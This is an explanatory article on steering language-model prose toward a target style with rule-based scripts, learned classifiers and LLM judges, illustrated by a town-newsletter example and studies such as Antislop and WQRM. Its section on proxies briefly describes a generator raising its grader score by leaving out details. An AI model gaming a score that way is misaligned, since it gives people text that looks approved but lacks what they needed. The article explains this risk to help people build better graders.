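# Using learned or rule-based graders to steer language-model output toward a target style: methods and limits

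## What does it mean to steer writing with a grader?

Steering a language model with a grader means using the grader's feedback to move the model's writing toward a chosen style. The model being steered is called the generator, and the chosen style is called the target style. A grader is anything that takes a text and returns a score, a label, a preference or a critique. It may be a short script that counts banned phrases, a model trained on labeled examples (a learned grader), or a general language model instructed to act as a critic (an LLM judge). The target style may belong to one author or to a publication, or it may exist only as a list of rules, such as a company's guidelines for its help pages.

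The obvious alternative to using a grader is to ask the generator for the style in plain words. This works but soon reaches its limit, partly because of how language models produce text and partly because of what style is.

### Tokens, sampling and the limits of a prompt

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and the step repeats. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

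P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Control means conditioning each token's probability on some C, such as "in the style of this newsletter", as well as on the tokens before it. A prompt is the easiest way to supply C. It shifts the probabilities but seldom reduces any of them to zero. Suppose a stock phrase has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any sentence. The chance that it appears at least once in a 40-sentence article is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. An instruction that halves the per-sentence rate still leaves a chance of about 18 percent.

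Examples in the prompt help a model match a person's style, but only to a limited extent. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six models to imitate 400 ordinary authors, giving them five samples of each author's writing and a summary of what to write. They then tested the imitations with classifiers trained for authorship verification, the task of deciding whether two texts come from the same person. On blogs, the classifiers accepted 17 to 21 percent of the imitations as the author's own, compared with 8 to 10 percent when the models had no samples. Raising the number of samples from two to ten changed little.

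Those models belong to the generation of GPT-4o, but newer ones also do poorly. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026. Each model received three Amazon reviews by one reviewer and had to write another on a different kind of product, for 100 reviewers in all. The imitations were scored with a style embedding, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts by the same writer lie close together. An imitation passed if it lay nearer to the reviewer's own texts than a threshold chosen to best separate same-author from different-author pairs. Five of the six models passed between 0 and 2.5 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5 percent of the time, but largely by copying, since it reproduced about 700 sentences word for word from the samples under each of two prompts. The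 second prompt, which added explicit style guidance and a warning against copying, raised Gemini's pass rate from 29 to 36 percent and barely changed the others'. No human readers took part, so the study doesn't show whether a reader would have noticed the differences that the embedding measured. The task may also have been easier than usual, because Gupta and Ishihara picked reviewers whose writing was unusually consistent, and most of the models found consistent authors easier to imitate.

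### What style is, and why content leaks into it

A common working definition treats style as a writer's recurring choices among ways of saying something, such as whether to open with the date or end with it, use "but" or "however", and put three facts in one sentence or give each its own. The linguist Stephen Ullmann held in 1957 that there is no question of style unless the writer can choose between alternative forms. *Revisiting Style, a Key Concept in Literary Studies* (Herrmann, van Dalen-Oskam and Schöch, 2015) lists choice among alternatives as one of six kinds of definition in use, along with style as deviation from a norm, as the expression of a personality and as artistic value. The paper itself defines style as a set of formal features of a text that one can observe by counting or by close reading. That definition suits anyone building a grader, because a grader can detect recurring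 features.

The phrase "ways of saying something" implies that the content stays fixed while the way of saying it varies. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued against this assumption, and against the idea that stylistic choices have to be conscious. In *The Status of Style* (1975), he imagines two historians of the same period, one of whom writes about military conflicts and the other about social change. They differ in what they say, but this is as much a difference of style as any difference in wording. The first historian's preference for battles is a habit that would also show in a book on another century.

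Goodman still distinguished style from content, because a writer can say very different things in much the same way. Herrmann and colleagues describe a strand of French literary theory that goes further, holding that any change of form fundamentally changes the meaning. They also describe a reply from linguistics, that the core meaning can stay the same while the connotations change. The linguists' view is enough for most practical steering. "The library reopens on Monday" and "Monday sees the library reopen" give the reader the same information. But whether to mention the cost of the repairs is a choice of content that, for Goodman, can also count as style, and an editor may care about it more than about the word order.

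The same difficulty arises in software. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of methods for rewriting text in another style, called the separation of style from content an open research question. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) tested whether a system, given a sentence, would prefer another in the same style with different content over one with the same content in a different style. The test is hard because the wrong answer shares so many words with the original. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) still found a large amount of content information in style embeddings. It also considers a definition that counts sentiment as content, because changing the sentiment changes what the text says. Goodman would have counted a writer's habitual gloom as style. No fact settles which is right, so whoever builds a grader has to decide where sentiment belongs.

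An authorship classifier can identify a writer by topic rather than style. When Wang and colleagues asked models to write news articles from a summary alone, with no sample of the journalist's prose, a classifier still ranked the correct journalist in its top five of 50 candidates at least 83 percent of the time. The models could hardly have imitated a style that wasn't in the prompt, so the classifier was recognizing the subjects each journalist usually covers.

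Goodman also wrote that people normally grasp a style without being able to break it down into features, and that the test of their grasp is how surely they sort works. Examples matter so much here because an editor who cannot write down her house style may still be able to sort 80 paragraphs by whether they follow it.

### One turn of the loop

For example, an editor runs a weekly town newsletter and uses a language model to turn her notes into paragraphs. The first step is to collect a reference set, the examples of good and bad work that define a grader's standard. Hers contains 40 paragraphs she approved and 40 she rejected.

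The second step is to build the grader. Suppose she trains a small one that scores each paragraph between 0 and 1, with higher scores for paragraphs that resemble the approved pile more than the rejected one.

Third, the generator writes. This week's notes read: library reopens Monday; closed eleven weeks for roof repairs; children's room shut until June. The first draft comes out as follows:

"In a move that underscores the town's commitment to learning, the library will reopen its doors on Monday, once again offering residents a vibrant space to connect and grow."

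Fourth, the grader scores the draft, and returns 0.21. Fifth, the result goes back to the generator. A bare number gives the generator little to work with, so the editor also has an LLM judge compare the draft with a few approved paragraphs and write a short critique: the draft comments on the news before giving it, and it leaves out the children's room. The generator revises:

"The library reopens on Monday, eleven weeks after the roof came off. The children's room stays shut until June."

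The grader returns 0.84. The sixth step is a stopping rule, which the editor set beforehand. The loop ends when the score reaches 0.8 or after five rounds, whichever comes first. Here it ends after one revision.

*Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a working loop of this kind for product reviews. Its reference set consists of a user's past reviews and other people's reviews of the same items, with no rejected examples. One model writes a draft, and a second comments on its tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance to the topic. The first model then revises, and the second compares the new draft with the old and keeps the better one. The process ends after five rounds. On Yelp reviews, an automatic score of likeness to the user's real review rose from 0.400 to 0.441, but it reached only 0.402 without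 the step that keeps the better draft. Critique and revision alone produced less than half of the full loop's gain on Goodreads reviews and two-fifths of it on Amazon reviews. Revising in response to criticism therefore does not reliably improve a draft, and a loop needs some way to return to an earlier one. The scores come from a language model of the same family as the critic, which is a reason for caution about their size.

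### Three places for the score to act

In the editor's loop, the score was applied to a finished draft. It can also be used earlier, to guide the choice of the next token, or later, to update the model.

To steer the next token, the software changes the generator's probabilities before it samples. Suppose the generator assigns 0.5 to "vibrant", 0.3 to "warm" and 0.2 to "quiet" after "offering residents a", and the grader cuts the weight of "vibrant" to a tenth. The weights become 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, so that they add up to one again, gives "vibrant" about 9 percent, "warm" 55 and "quiet" 36. This method acts before the word is chosen, but the grader has to work from an unfinished sentence, and the operator needs access to the generator's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

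A grader of whole drafts needs no such access. It can pick the highest-scoring of several drafts, a method known as best-of-n, or send a draft back with criticism, as the newsletter editor did. Because it sees the whole paragraph, it can assess the order of the facts and notice what is missing. The drawback is that the model must generate several drafts of every paragraph.

Finally, the score can change the model's weights, the numbers that produce the probabilities. The generator writes many texts, the grader scores them, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. A score used this way is called a reward. After training, the generator can run without the grader, so each new paragraph takes less computation. But training also builds any mistake in the grader's standard into the weights, and removing it takes another round of training or a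 return to the old weights.

Liang and colleagues similarly divide the field into methods that intervene during training and methods that intervene during generation. An operator can use both.

### Matching a writer, avoiding habits, writing better

People who want a grader for "style" may want text that matches one writer, text free of certain habits, such as the stock phrases that mark machine prose, or better writing. Liang and colleagues treat imitating a personal style and banning particular terms as different kinds of control, and qualities such as fluency and variety as standards that the text should meet under any control.

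A text can meet one of these goals and fail another. A faithful imitation of a dull writer will be dull, and a draft with every cliché removed may not sound like anyone in particular. In one follow-up test on Reddit posts, Wang and colleagues chose writing samples that matched the target text in length. The share of imitations that a commercial AI detector classified as human rose from 11 to 52 percent, but the share closest to the right author's measured style fell from 72 to 57 percent.

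Of the three aims, writing better is the hardest to capture in a reference set. A writer's own texts set the standard for imitating that writer, and a list partly covers unwanted habits, but people disagree about which writing is better. The newsletter editor's two piles probably mix all three aims. She may have rejected one paragraph because it did not sound like the newsletter, another for the word "vibrant", and a third because it was confusing. A grader trained only on her labels gets the same "rejected" for all three. Noting the reason beside each paragraph would take her very little effort.

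### The score as a proxy

Whichever aim the editor has, the grader's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. Her revised paragraph scored 0.84 and reads well, but it says the roof came off, while the notes mention roof repairs. A style grader isn't designed to penalize factual errors like this.

Proxies for style are also least reliable where a steering loop depends on them most, in comparing one model-written text with another. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had graders choose which of two texts was closer in style to a reference. The best grader, GPT-4.1 acting as judge, was right 96 percent of the time when the wrong answer came from another genre, but 68 percent of the time when a model had written both texts and had been given a sample of the author's prose for only one of them.

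An imperfect proxy may work well enough when it is used only for measurement, but Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Optimizing for the score rewards any change that raises it, including changes that don't improve the quality it used to track. For instance, if the editor's approved paragraphs are shorter than the rejected ones, a generator optimized hard enough can raise its score by leaving out details, such as the children's room.

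## What can a script measure about style?

The grader that needs the least computing power is a script, a short program that applies fixed rules to a text and always returns the same result for the same words. It can count and find particular strings of characters. Most recent script graders come from people who want machine prose without its usual patterns, but scholars were counting words to tell authors apart long before language models could write a paragraph.

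### Banned words and patterns

The simplest check is a list of banned words. The newsletter editor could reject any draft that contains "vibrant" or "underscores". A script can also search for patterns, using regular expressions. `\w+` matches a run of letters or digits and `\b` matches the edge of a word, so `\b(\w+), not (\w+)\b` matches "keywords, not questions" and any other phrase of that form.

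*Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026) describes a published checker made of such rules. It deducts 2 points each for about 80 words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and 3 points each for about 50 stock phrases. Other rules penalize runs of six or more bullet points, or more than one em dash per 150 words. The first version subtracted the penalties from 100. It gave a score of 100 to a blog post that Tramel had written with an AI agent's help, and then a reader pointed out how repetitive the post was. The post kept using "X, not Y" pairs and clipped verdicts such as "Useful, but incremental", which contained no words on the list. Tramel added the pattern above, and another for very short sentences in which a comma precedes "but", "yet" or a similar word.

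Some writers turn to scripts after instructions have failed. In *Co-Writing a Novel With an Agent*, a novelist recalls spending days making a style guide longer and more precise. The agent accepted the guide, but its next scene didn't follow it. The novelist got better results by moving all the prohibitions into a separate revision pass that ends with regular-expression checks. The agent reports each pattern's count and line numbers, fixes the obvious violations and leaves the ones that depend on context to the novelist.

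### Finding the overused words

A handmade list contains only what its maker has noticed. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compute the list instead. For a word or phrase p, they divide its frequency in a model's output by its frequency in human writing:

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

The researchers had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. They took the human frequencies of single words from wordfreq, a software library, and those of two- and three-word phrases from a collection of Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books. They removed very common words before counting phrases, so "heart hammered against her ribs" became "heart hammered ribs". Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, used that phrase 1,192 times as often as it appeared in the human text, and the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often.

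The figure of 85,513 for "Elara" is a ratio of Gemma's rate of use to the human rate, not a count, and it is so large partly because people hardly ever write the name. Suppose a word occurs 50 times in a million words of model output and once in 100 million words of human writing. Its ratio is 5,000. One more human occurrence would cut that to 2,500, and with no human occurrences the ratio would be undefined, because the human rate would be zero. The ranking of rare words therefore depends heavily on which texts happened to be in the human collection.

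Ratios are also unreliable when a word or phrase appears only a few times in the model's output. A sample report for *slop score* (2026), a tool that also lists over-represented words, gives "heavier like" a ratio of 7,364 based on five uses. "Flickered", with 42 uses, gets a lower ratio of 5,756, though a reader would surely notice it sooner.

As a safeguard, Paech and colleagues require a pattern to appear in responses to at least three prompts, which excludes a character's name repeated throughout a single story. They also set a separate, smaller quota for patterns that never occur in the human collection. One configuration for a list of 2,000 items includes 920 words that occur in the human collection and 80 that don't.

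Lists of overused words and phrases differ from model to model, though they are more alike within a model family than across families. Some entries recur across most models. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5 percent of the 67 models tested, and "voice barely whisper" was among the top 40 three-word phrases for 68.7 percent. The lists also depend on the kind of writing. A list drawn from fiction would be of little use for a town newsletter, and *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) first applied its own automatic search to scientific English.

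A list of overused phrases goes out of date once someone uses it to change a model's output. Paech and colleagues block the phrases on their list during generation with the Antislop sampler, and train models to avoid them with FTPO. Their software recomputes the list after the first round of bans to catch phrases that become overused only once the original ones are banned.

### Length, readability and variety

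A script needs two numbers to describe sentence length, an average and a measure of how much the lengths vary. For the second, checkers often use the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In texts of at least five sentences, Slop Guard penalizes a value below 0.3, on the theory that machine prose has too even a rhythm. The editor's revised paragraph about the library has two sentences, of 12 and 7 words. Their mean is 9.5 and their standard deviation 2.5, so the coefficient is 0.26. That is below the threshold, but two sentences are too few to judge rhythm, and the rule doesn't apply. The same calculation works for paragraph lengths.

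Readability formulas combine sentence length with word length. The Gunning Fog index uses the share of words with three or more syllables, while the Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses the average number of syllables per word. Both give the result as a school grade. They suit a help page that has to stay below a certain reading level. They are crude measures of style, since shuffling the words inside every sentence would leave both scores unchanged.

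The usual first measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared a memoir generated by ChatGPT in 2022 with an excerpt of about the same length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. The ratio was 0.074 for ChatGPT and 0.151 for Adams. For four-word sequences, it was 0.756 for ChatGPT and 0.989 for Adams, who hardly repeated any.

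The comparison works only because the two texts are about equally long. Every text reuses more of its words as it goes on, so the ratio falls with length. The second half of Samuel Beckett's *Lessness* introduces no new words, but in Massaro's figures the text still scores 0.112, well above the ChatGPT memoir, because it is only about 1,500 words long and the memoir has 31,000. One correction divides the number of distinct words by the square root of the total number of words, which gives *Lessness* 4.4, the memoir 13.1 and Adams 26.5. Another computes the ordinary ratio in a sliding window of, say, 500 words and averages the results. Paech and colleagues average several such measures. None of these measures distinguishes a tic from deliberate repetition, which Massaro points out can give a passage its force.

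### Function words and Burrows's Delta

A script can detect bad habits in a draft by checking for banned words and calculating variety scores. To measure how closely the draft matches one writer's style, scholars count function words, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. These words occur in every text, depend little on its topic and are hard for a writer to control consistently, according to *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026).

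The standard measure is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, set out the calculation. It starts with a collection of texts and its n most frequent words. For each word, a text's frequency p becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations σ by which it lies above or below the collection's mean μ:

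z = (p − μ) / σ

Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

Δ(T₁, T₂) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ⁽¹⁾ − zᵢ⁽²⁾|

Real studies use hundreds of words, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose the target writer's z-scores for "the", "but" and "so" are −1, 1 and 2, meaning she uses "the" less than most writers and "so" much more. A draft has z-scores of 0.5, −1 and −0.5.

| Word | Target | Draft | Difference | Revision | Difference |
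|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| but | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| so | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Delta | | | 2.0 | | 0.67 |

The draft's differences add up to 6, and a third of that gives a Delta of 2.0. The revision lowers Delta to 0.67. Pronin and Kazartsev stress that each word's share of the distance can be measured separately, which makes Delta useful for feedback as well as scoring. In the draft, "so" contributes most, and in the revision, "but" accounts for half of the remaining distance. The mean μ cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another, so each difference is the gap in frequency divided by σ. A word that most writers use at nearly the same rate has a small σ, so even a slight departure from that rate counts heavily.

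A Delta of 0.67 means little by itself, so a style grader needs other writers for comparison. Scholars likewise use the measure to find the nearest of several candidate authors, as in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026). *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) proposes converting the distances into probabilities by computing e^(−cΔ) for each candidate, where c is a constant, and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With c set to 1, a revision that lies 0.67 from the target writer and 1.2 from the only other candidate gets a 63 percent probability of being the target writer's.

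Both studies also warn about the choice of words. Characters' names have to come off the list because their frequencies differ greatly between books without revealing anything about style, and the texts should belong to the same genre. Short texts are also a problem when steering a generator. One extra "the" in the 19-word library paragraph would raise that word's frequency by about five percentage points, so the editor would do better to apply Delta to a month of paragraphs at once.

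### From many checks to one score

A steering loop usually needs a single score. *NC Bench*, a benchmark from the writing-software maker Novelcrafter, produces one by averaging. One of its tests runs 30 checks on a story, each with a target, such as no more than one "not X but Y" construction per 1,000 words or a coefficient of variation of at least 0.4 for sentence length. A story scores 100 percent on each check whose target it meets and less on the others. In a run that NC Bench (2026) published in July, a romance scene of about 2,900 words by GPT-5.6 Terra met 19 of the 30 targets and had an unweighted average score of 87.6 percent.

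A plain average gives extra weight to anything that several checks measure. Five of the 30 checks concern how sentences begin, and they account for 69 percent of the points the scene lost. Nothing suggests that readers care that much about sentence openings. Factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, can reveal such overlaps. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses it to compare 16 models on a few interpretable dimensions.

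Tramel's revised Slop Guard uses a formula instead of an average:

score = 100 × e^(−0.04 × density)

Density is the number of penalty points per 1,000 words. A density of 5 gives a score of 82, and a density of 20 gives 45. Tramel considers one contrast pair such as "X, not Y" ordinary English but five in a short post a tic, so the penalty for patterns like this grows with repetition. The second occurrence counts 3.5 times as much as the first, and the third counts six times as much.

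The editor still needs a passing threshold for the score, which she can choose using the reference set. Suppose she runs her checks on its 40 approved and 40 rejected paragraphs. At a threshold of 70, 36 approved paragraphs pass, but so do 12 rejected ones. At 80, only 29 approved paragraphs pass, along with 5 rejected ones. She can use the stricter threshold if a failed paragraph is just revised again automatically, but she may prefer 70 if it is thrown away. Either way, she should confirm the choice on paragraphs she didn't use when writing the rules.

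Tramel set thresholds using seven essays by well-known technical writers, all from before 2020, aiming for human essays to score above 80 and the repetitive blog post about 50. After tuning, five of the seven essays scored between 81 and 91, the post scored 45, and an unedited ChatGPT post scored 12. The repetitive post's score is weak evidence because Tramel adjusted the rules with that post in mind. A run on 9,000 old American newspaper texts is a better test, though only of false alarms. Most of these texts scored between 80 and 100, with a long tail below.

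The worst failure among the essays was a 1986 lecture by the mathematician Richard Hamming, which scored 39. Tramel attributes this to the habits of speech that accumulate in a 14,000-word transcript. The repetition penalty probably makes the problem worse, since it depends on the number of occurrences, not their rate. A tenth contrast pair counts 23.5 times as much as the first, whether the text has 1,000 words or 14,000. Tramel therefore recommends using the tool on prose about as long as a blog post and revising anything that scores under 60.

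### What the counts miss

The main advantages of scripts are practical. Slop Guard checks a typical blog post in a few milliseconds and costs nothing per draft. It also returns each matched phrase with its penalty, so a writer can see why a draft failed and ignore a penalty that makes no sense.

A script will produce some silly flags because it can't detect whether a word suits its context. NC Bench's list of 290 words typical of AI includes "footsteps", and it marked down the romance scene for using the word once, although the characters are listening to something on the stairs. Paech and colleagues note that a strict ban on "tapestry" would be absurd if a user asked for an essay on tapestry weaving. Scripts can also misjudge punctuation. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* mentions that Emily Dickinson's admirers are irritated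 to see the em dash treated as a sign of AI.

A script also cannot judge whether a metaphor makes sense. In the romance scene, a suit is cut so sharply that "it made the dingy yellow hall light look deliberate". The checks flagged "sharply" and "look". A human editor would more likely ask how a suit could make light look deliberate.

A generator steered by pattern counts can also satisfy a rule while keeping the banned habit in another form. NC Bench found no "not X but Y" constructions in the scene and gave it full marks on that check, but the scene contains "Not footsteps. The slow, dragging scrape of something heavy", which makes the same contrast across two sentences. Another check reported that no sentence opened with a subordinating conjunction and scored the scene at zero, although at least two sentences begin with "When". That looks like a bug, and it is easy to catch because the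 report and the story are published side by side.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to measure how much a script's counts miss. They asked professional copy-editors to mark faults in news articles and search answers, and to judge whether each text as a whole was "slop", or low-quality machine prose. In the news articles, five faults predicted that verdict: irrelevance, low information density, bias, incoherence and the wrong tone. They found no reliable automatic measure of irrelevance, incoherence or tone. The Gunning Fog index measures word complexity, but word complexity did not significantly predict the verdict.

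They then fitted a linear model, a weighted sum, to all the automatic measures they had. On a scale where a perfect model scores 1, it scored 0.52 for news (0.25 for guessing) and 0.55 for search answers (0.27 for guessing). The editors' labels may account for some of the shortfall, because the three editors agreed with one another only a little more often than chance would predict. The measures do carry information about quality, but this model's weights came from the editors' labels, not from a rule-maker's guess at, for example, a 2-point penalty for "delve".

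## How is a grader learned from good and bad examples?

A learned grader gets its standard from examples instead of rules. The builder supplies texts with labels, scores or preferences, and a training procedure adjusts the model so that its output agrees with them as often as possible. The newsletter editor's 40 approved and 40 rejected paragraphs are enough to illustrate this, but a grader would need many more to judge new subjects reliably.

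### Labels, scores and pairs

The simplest design is a classifier, which estimates the probability that a text belongs to a given class, such as "approved". It first turns the paragraph into a list of numbers. These can be word counts like a script's, but most current graders take them from an encoder, a language model that reads a whole text and outputs numbers instead of more text. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a sum z, and converts z to a probability with the logistic function σ:

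σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The editor's grader returned 0.21 for the first library draft, a sum of about −1.3, and 0.84 for the revision, a sum of about 1.7. During training, the penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. An approved paragraph scored 0.84 gets a penalty of 0.17, and one scored 0.21 gets a penalty of 1.56. The procedure changes each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the average penalty, then repeats this many times.

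A scalar scorer learns from numbers instead. The editor could mark each paragraph from 1 to 10, and training would reduce the squared difference between her mark and the scorer's. If she marked a paragraph 8, predicting 6 gives a squared error of 4, while predicting 7 gives 1. A mark carries more information than a yes or no, but the scale is hard to apply consistently, and she might give the same paragraph a 7 in March and a 6 in June.

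Many people find it easier to say which of two texts is better. A pairwise grader gives each text a score s and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b) = σ(s(a) − s(b))

Equal scores give each text a 50 percent chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring text about a 73 percent chance, a gap of 2 about 88 percent and a gap of 3 about 95 percent. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's until the probabilities fit the choices people made. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. If the editor switched to a pairwise grader, she could therefore no longer use 0.8 as her stopping rule and would need to score her reference set to pick a new threshold.

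Some newer graders write a critique of both texts before choosing one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnGRICH* that these graders often choose correctly after a poor critique because there are only two options, and the usual training then reinforces the critique along with the choice. They use a second model, only during training, to list the points a sound critique should cover and check whether the grader covered them correctly. The second model learns to do this from 12,000 pairs with human critiques, then applies the same kind of check to 48,000 pairs that have only a preference label.

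### Style embeddings

A style embedding needs no verdicts on quality, only a record of who wrote what. Its training is contrastive, meaning that the encoder learns by comparing texts. Each step takes an anchor text, another text by the same author (the positive) and a text by someone else (the negative). The encoder turns each into a list of numbers, and training pulls the positive toward the anchor and pushes the negative away. One common penalty is:

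loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

Here d is the distance between two texts' lists of numbers, and m is a margin that the builder chooses. If the positive is 0.6 from the anchor, the negative is 0.7 from it, and the margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.2. Once the negative is at least 0.3 farther from the anchor than the positive, the loss is zero and these three texts have no further effect on the encoder. After training on enough authors, the encoder can also place texts by writers who were not in the training data.

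To grade drafts with embeddings, the editor could average the embeddings of her approved paragraphs and score each draft by its distance from that average. She wouldn't need any rejected paragraphs, but the score would measure only a draft's similarity to the approved ones, not its quality.

### When the grader learns the topic

Suppose all the approved paragraphs happen to be about gardening and all the rejected ones about software. "Tomatoes" then appears only in approved paragraphs and "update" only in rejected ones. These words predict the editor's labels, so training gives them large weights. The grader may score "In a vibrant celebration of growth, tomatoes remind us what community means" close to 1 and a plain sentence about a software update close to 0.

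This problem is called confounding. Topic and approval vary together in the examples, so the examples don't show which one the labels reflect. Testing the grader on more paragraphs from the same two columns wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same words would predict the labels there too.

Literary data carry the same risk. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to tell which of five nineteenth-century novelists wrote a sentence. It reached 87 percent accuracy, but the 115,471 sentences in the collection differ in content as well as style. When the researchers reviewed some machine-written imitations, they took a reference to Mississippi as a sign of Mark Twain and a woman shopping as typical of Jane Austen. A classifier could use the same clues, so we can't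 tell from its accuracy how much it relied on style and how much on content.

The surest remedy is to use matched pairs, which are good and bad versions of the same content. The editor could collect a version she would print and a version she would reject, both written from the same notes. If she can't get matched versions, she can at least match the topics, for example by pairing rejected gardening paragraphs with approved ones. For a style embedding, the negative comes from another author writing on the anchor's subject and, if possible, the positive comes from the anchor's author writing on a different subject. Sorting texts by subject then increases the loss.

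The builder of a grader also has to divide the examples properly between training and testing. If sentences from one novel fall on both sides, the grader can pass the test by recognizing the characters' names. Splitting by author puts all of a writer's work on one side, so the test measures whether the standard carries over to new writers. This split suits a general grader of quality or an embedding. A grader for one writer has to train on some of that writer's work, so its builder should hold back whole pieces for testing, preferably on new subjects. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* provides another useful check, a test that sets shared style against shared content.

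Massaro argues that style and meaning don't separate cleanly even when matching controls the subject of a text. Massaro compared about eight million words of machine text with the same amount of human text. Distinct four-word sequences made up 69 percent of all four-word sequences in the machine text and 89 percent in the human text. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the machine text and 870 times in the human text. A simple program that picks each word according to the three before it would have more words to choose from at each step if it used only sequences from the human text than if it used only those from the machine text, so it would produce more different sentences. Massaro concludes that a writer with a smaller stock of phrases expresses fewer ideas in the same space.

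That conclusion assumes that different word sequences make different claims. Massaro calls this assumption coarse, and paraphrases are an obvious exception. Massaro also didn't test a grader. But a weaker version of the argument does apply to graders. An editor who deletes "a testament to the town's resilience" removes both a stock phrase and a claim about the town. Even a well-matched pair will usually differ a little in content, so a grader trained on many such pairs will pick up some of the editors' preferences about what to say.

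### Learning from edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) is the most thorough study of a grader trained on matched pairs. It uses the LAMP corpus, which contains 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, each paired with a version edited by a professionally trained writer. The paragraphs run from 150 to 400 words and include fiction and non-fiction. Both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. In one paragraph, about a narrator sitting in a car during a storm, the editor cut "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart" and kept "The rain intensified." After this and other edits, the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

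The editors made about eight changes per passage, so the two versions share the same events and many sentences. This overlap is the main advantage of edits over unrelated good and bad texts. If a pairwise grader's score is a weighted sum of word counts, and "rain" occurs three times in both versions, it adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect the difference between them. Only the words that the editor changed can affect the prediction. If the good example were a magazine story about a divorce and the bad one a chatbot's story about a lighthouse, every name, place and plot point could explain the label, and a thousand examples would be too few to rule them all out.

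Edits can still contain misleading patterns. If editors mostly cut, the grader can learn to favor shorter text. And in every LAMP training pair the better version is the one a human changed, so a grader might learn to detect human involvement instead of good writing.

Each time the newsletter editor corrects a draft, she can save the text before and after her changes as another matched pair.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their graders on 1,000 of the LAMP pairs, keeping 67 for tuning and 215 for testing. Each training pair supplied two comparison examples, one in each order, so a paragraph's position gave no clue to its quality. It also supplied two scoring examples, one for each version. This made 2,000 examples for a pairwise grader, 2,000 for a scalar one, and 4,000 for a grader trained on both tasks. They called the graders Writing Quality Reward Models, or WQRM, and built some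 on ModernBERT-Large, an encoder, and others on Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model that generates text. The pairwise graders read both paragraphs together and pick the better one, rather than subtracting one score from another as the Bradley-Terry model does.

To test whether the best grader responded to individual edits, researchers undid all the edits in the LAMP test paragraphs, then restored them one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the training data contained only unedited and fully edited paragraphs.

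### What 74 percent accuracy means

For a wider test, Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled the Writing Quality benchmark, which contains 4,729 judgments of which of two texts is better written. The table shows the percentage of correct choices four systems made on each of the benchmark's five parts. WQRM here refers to the best trained grader, a ModernBERT model trained on both tasks. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI text, and o3 and GPT-4o are general OpenAI models prompted to act as graders.

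| Part | Texts compared | Judgments | WQRM | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors and AI imitations | 1,120 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 144 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| LAMP-test | AI paragraphs and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | Prize-winning authors and student imitators | 300 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
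| LM Arena | AI answers, judged by the public | 1,959 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average | | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

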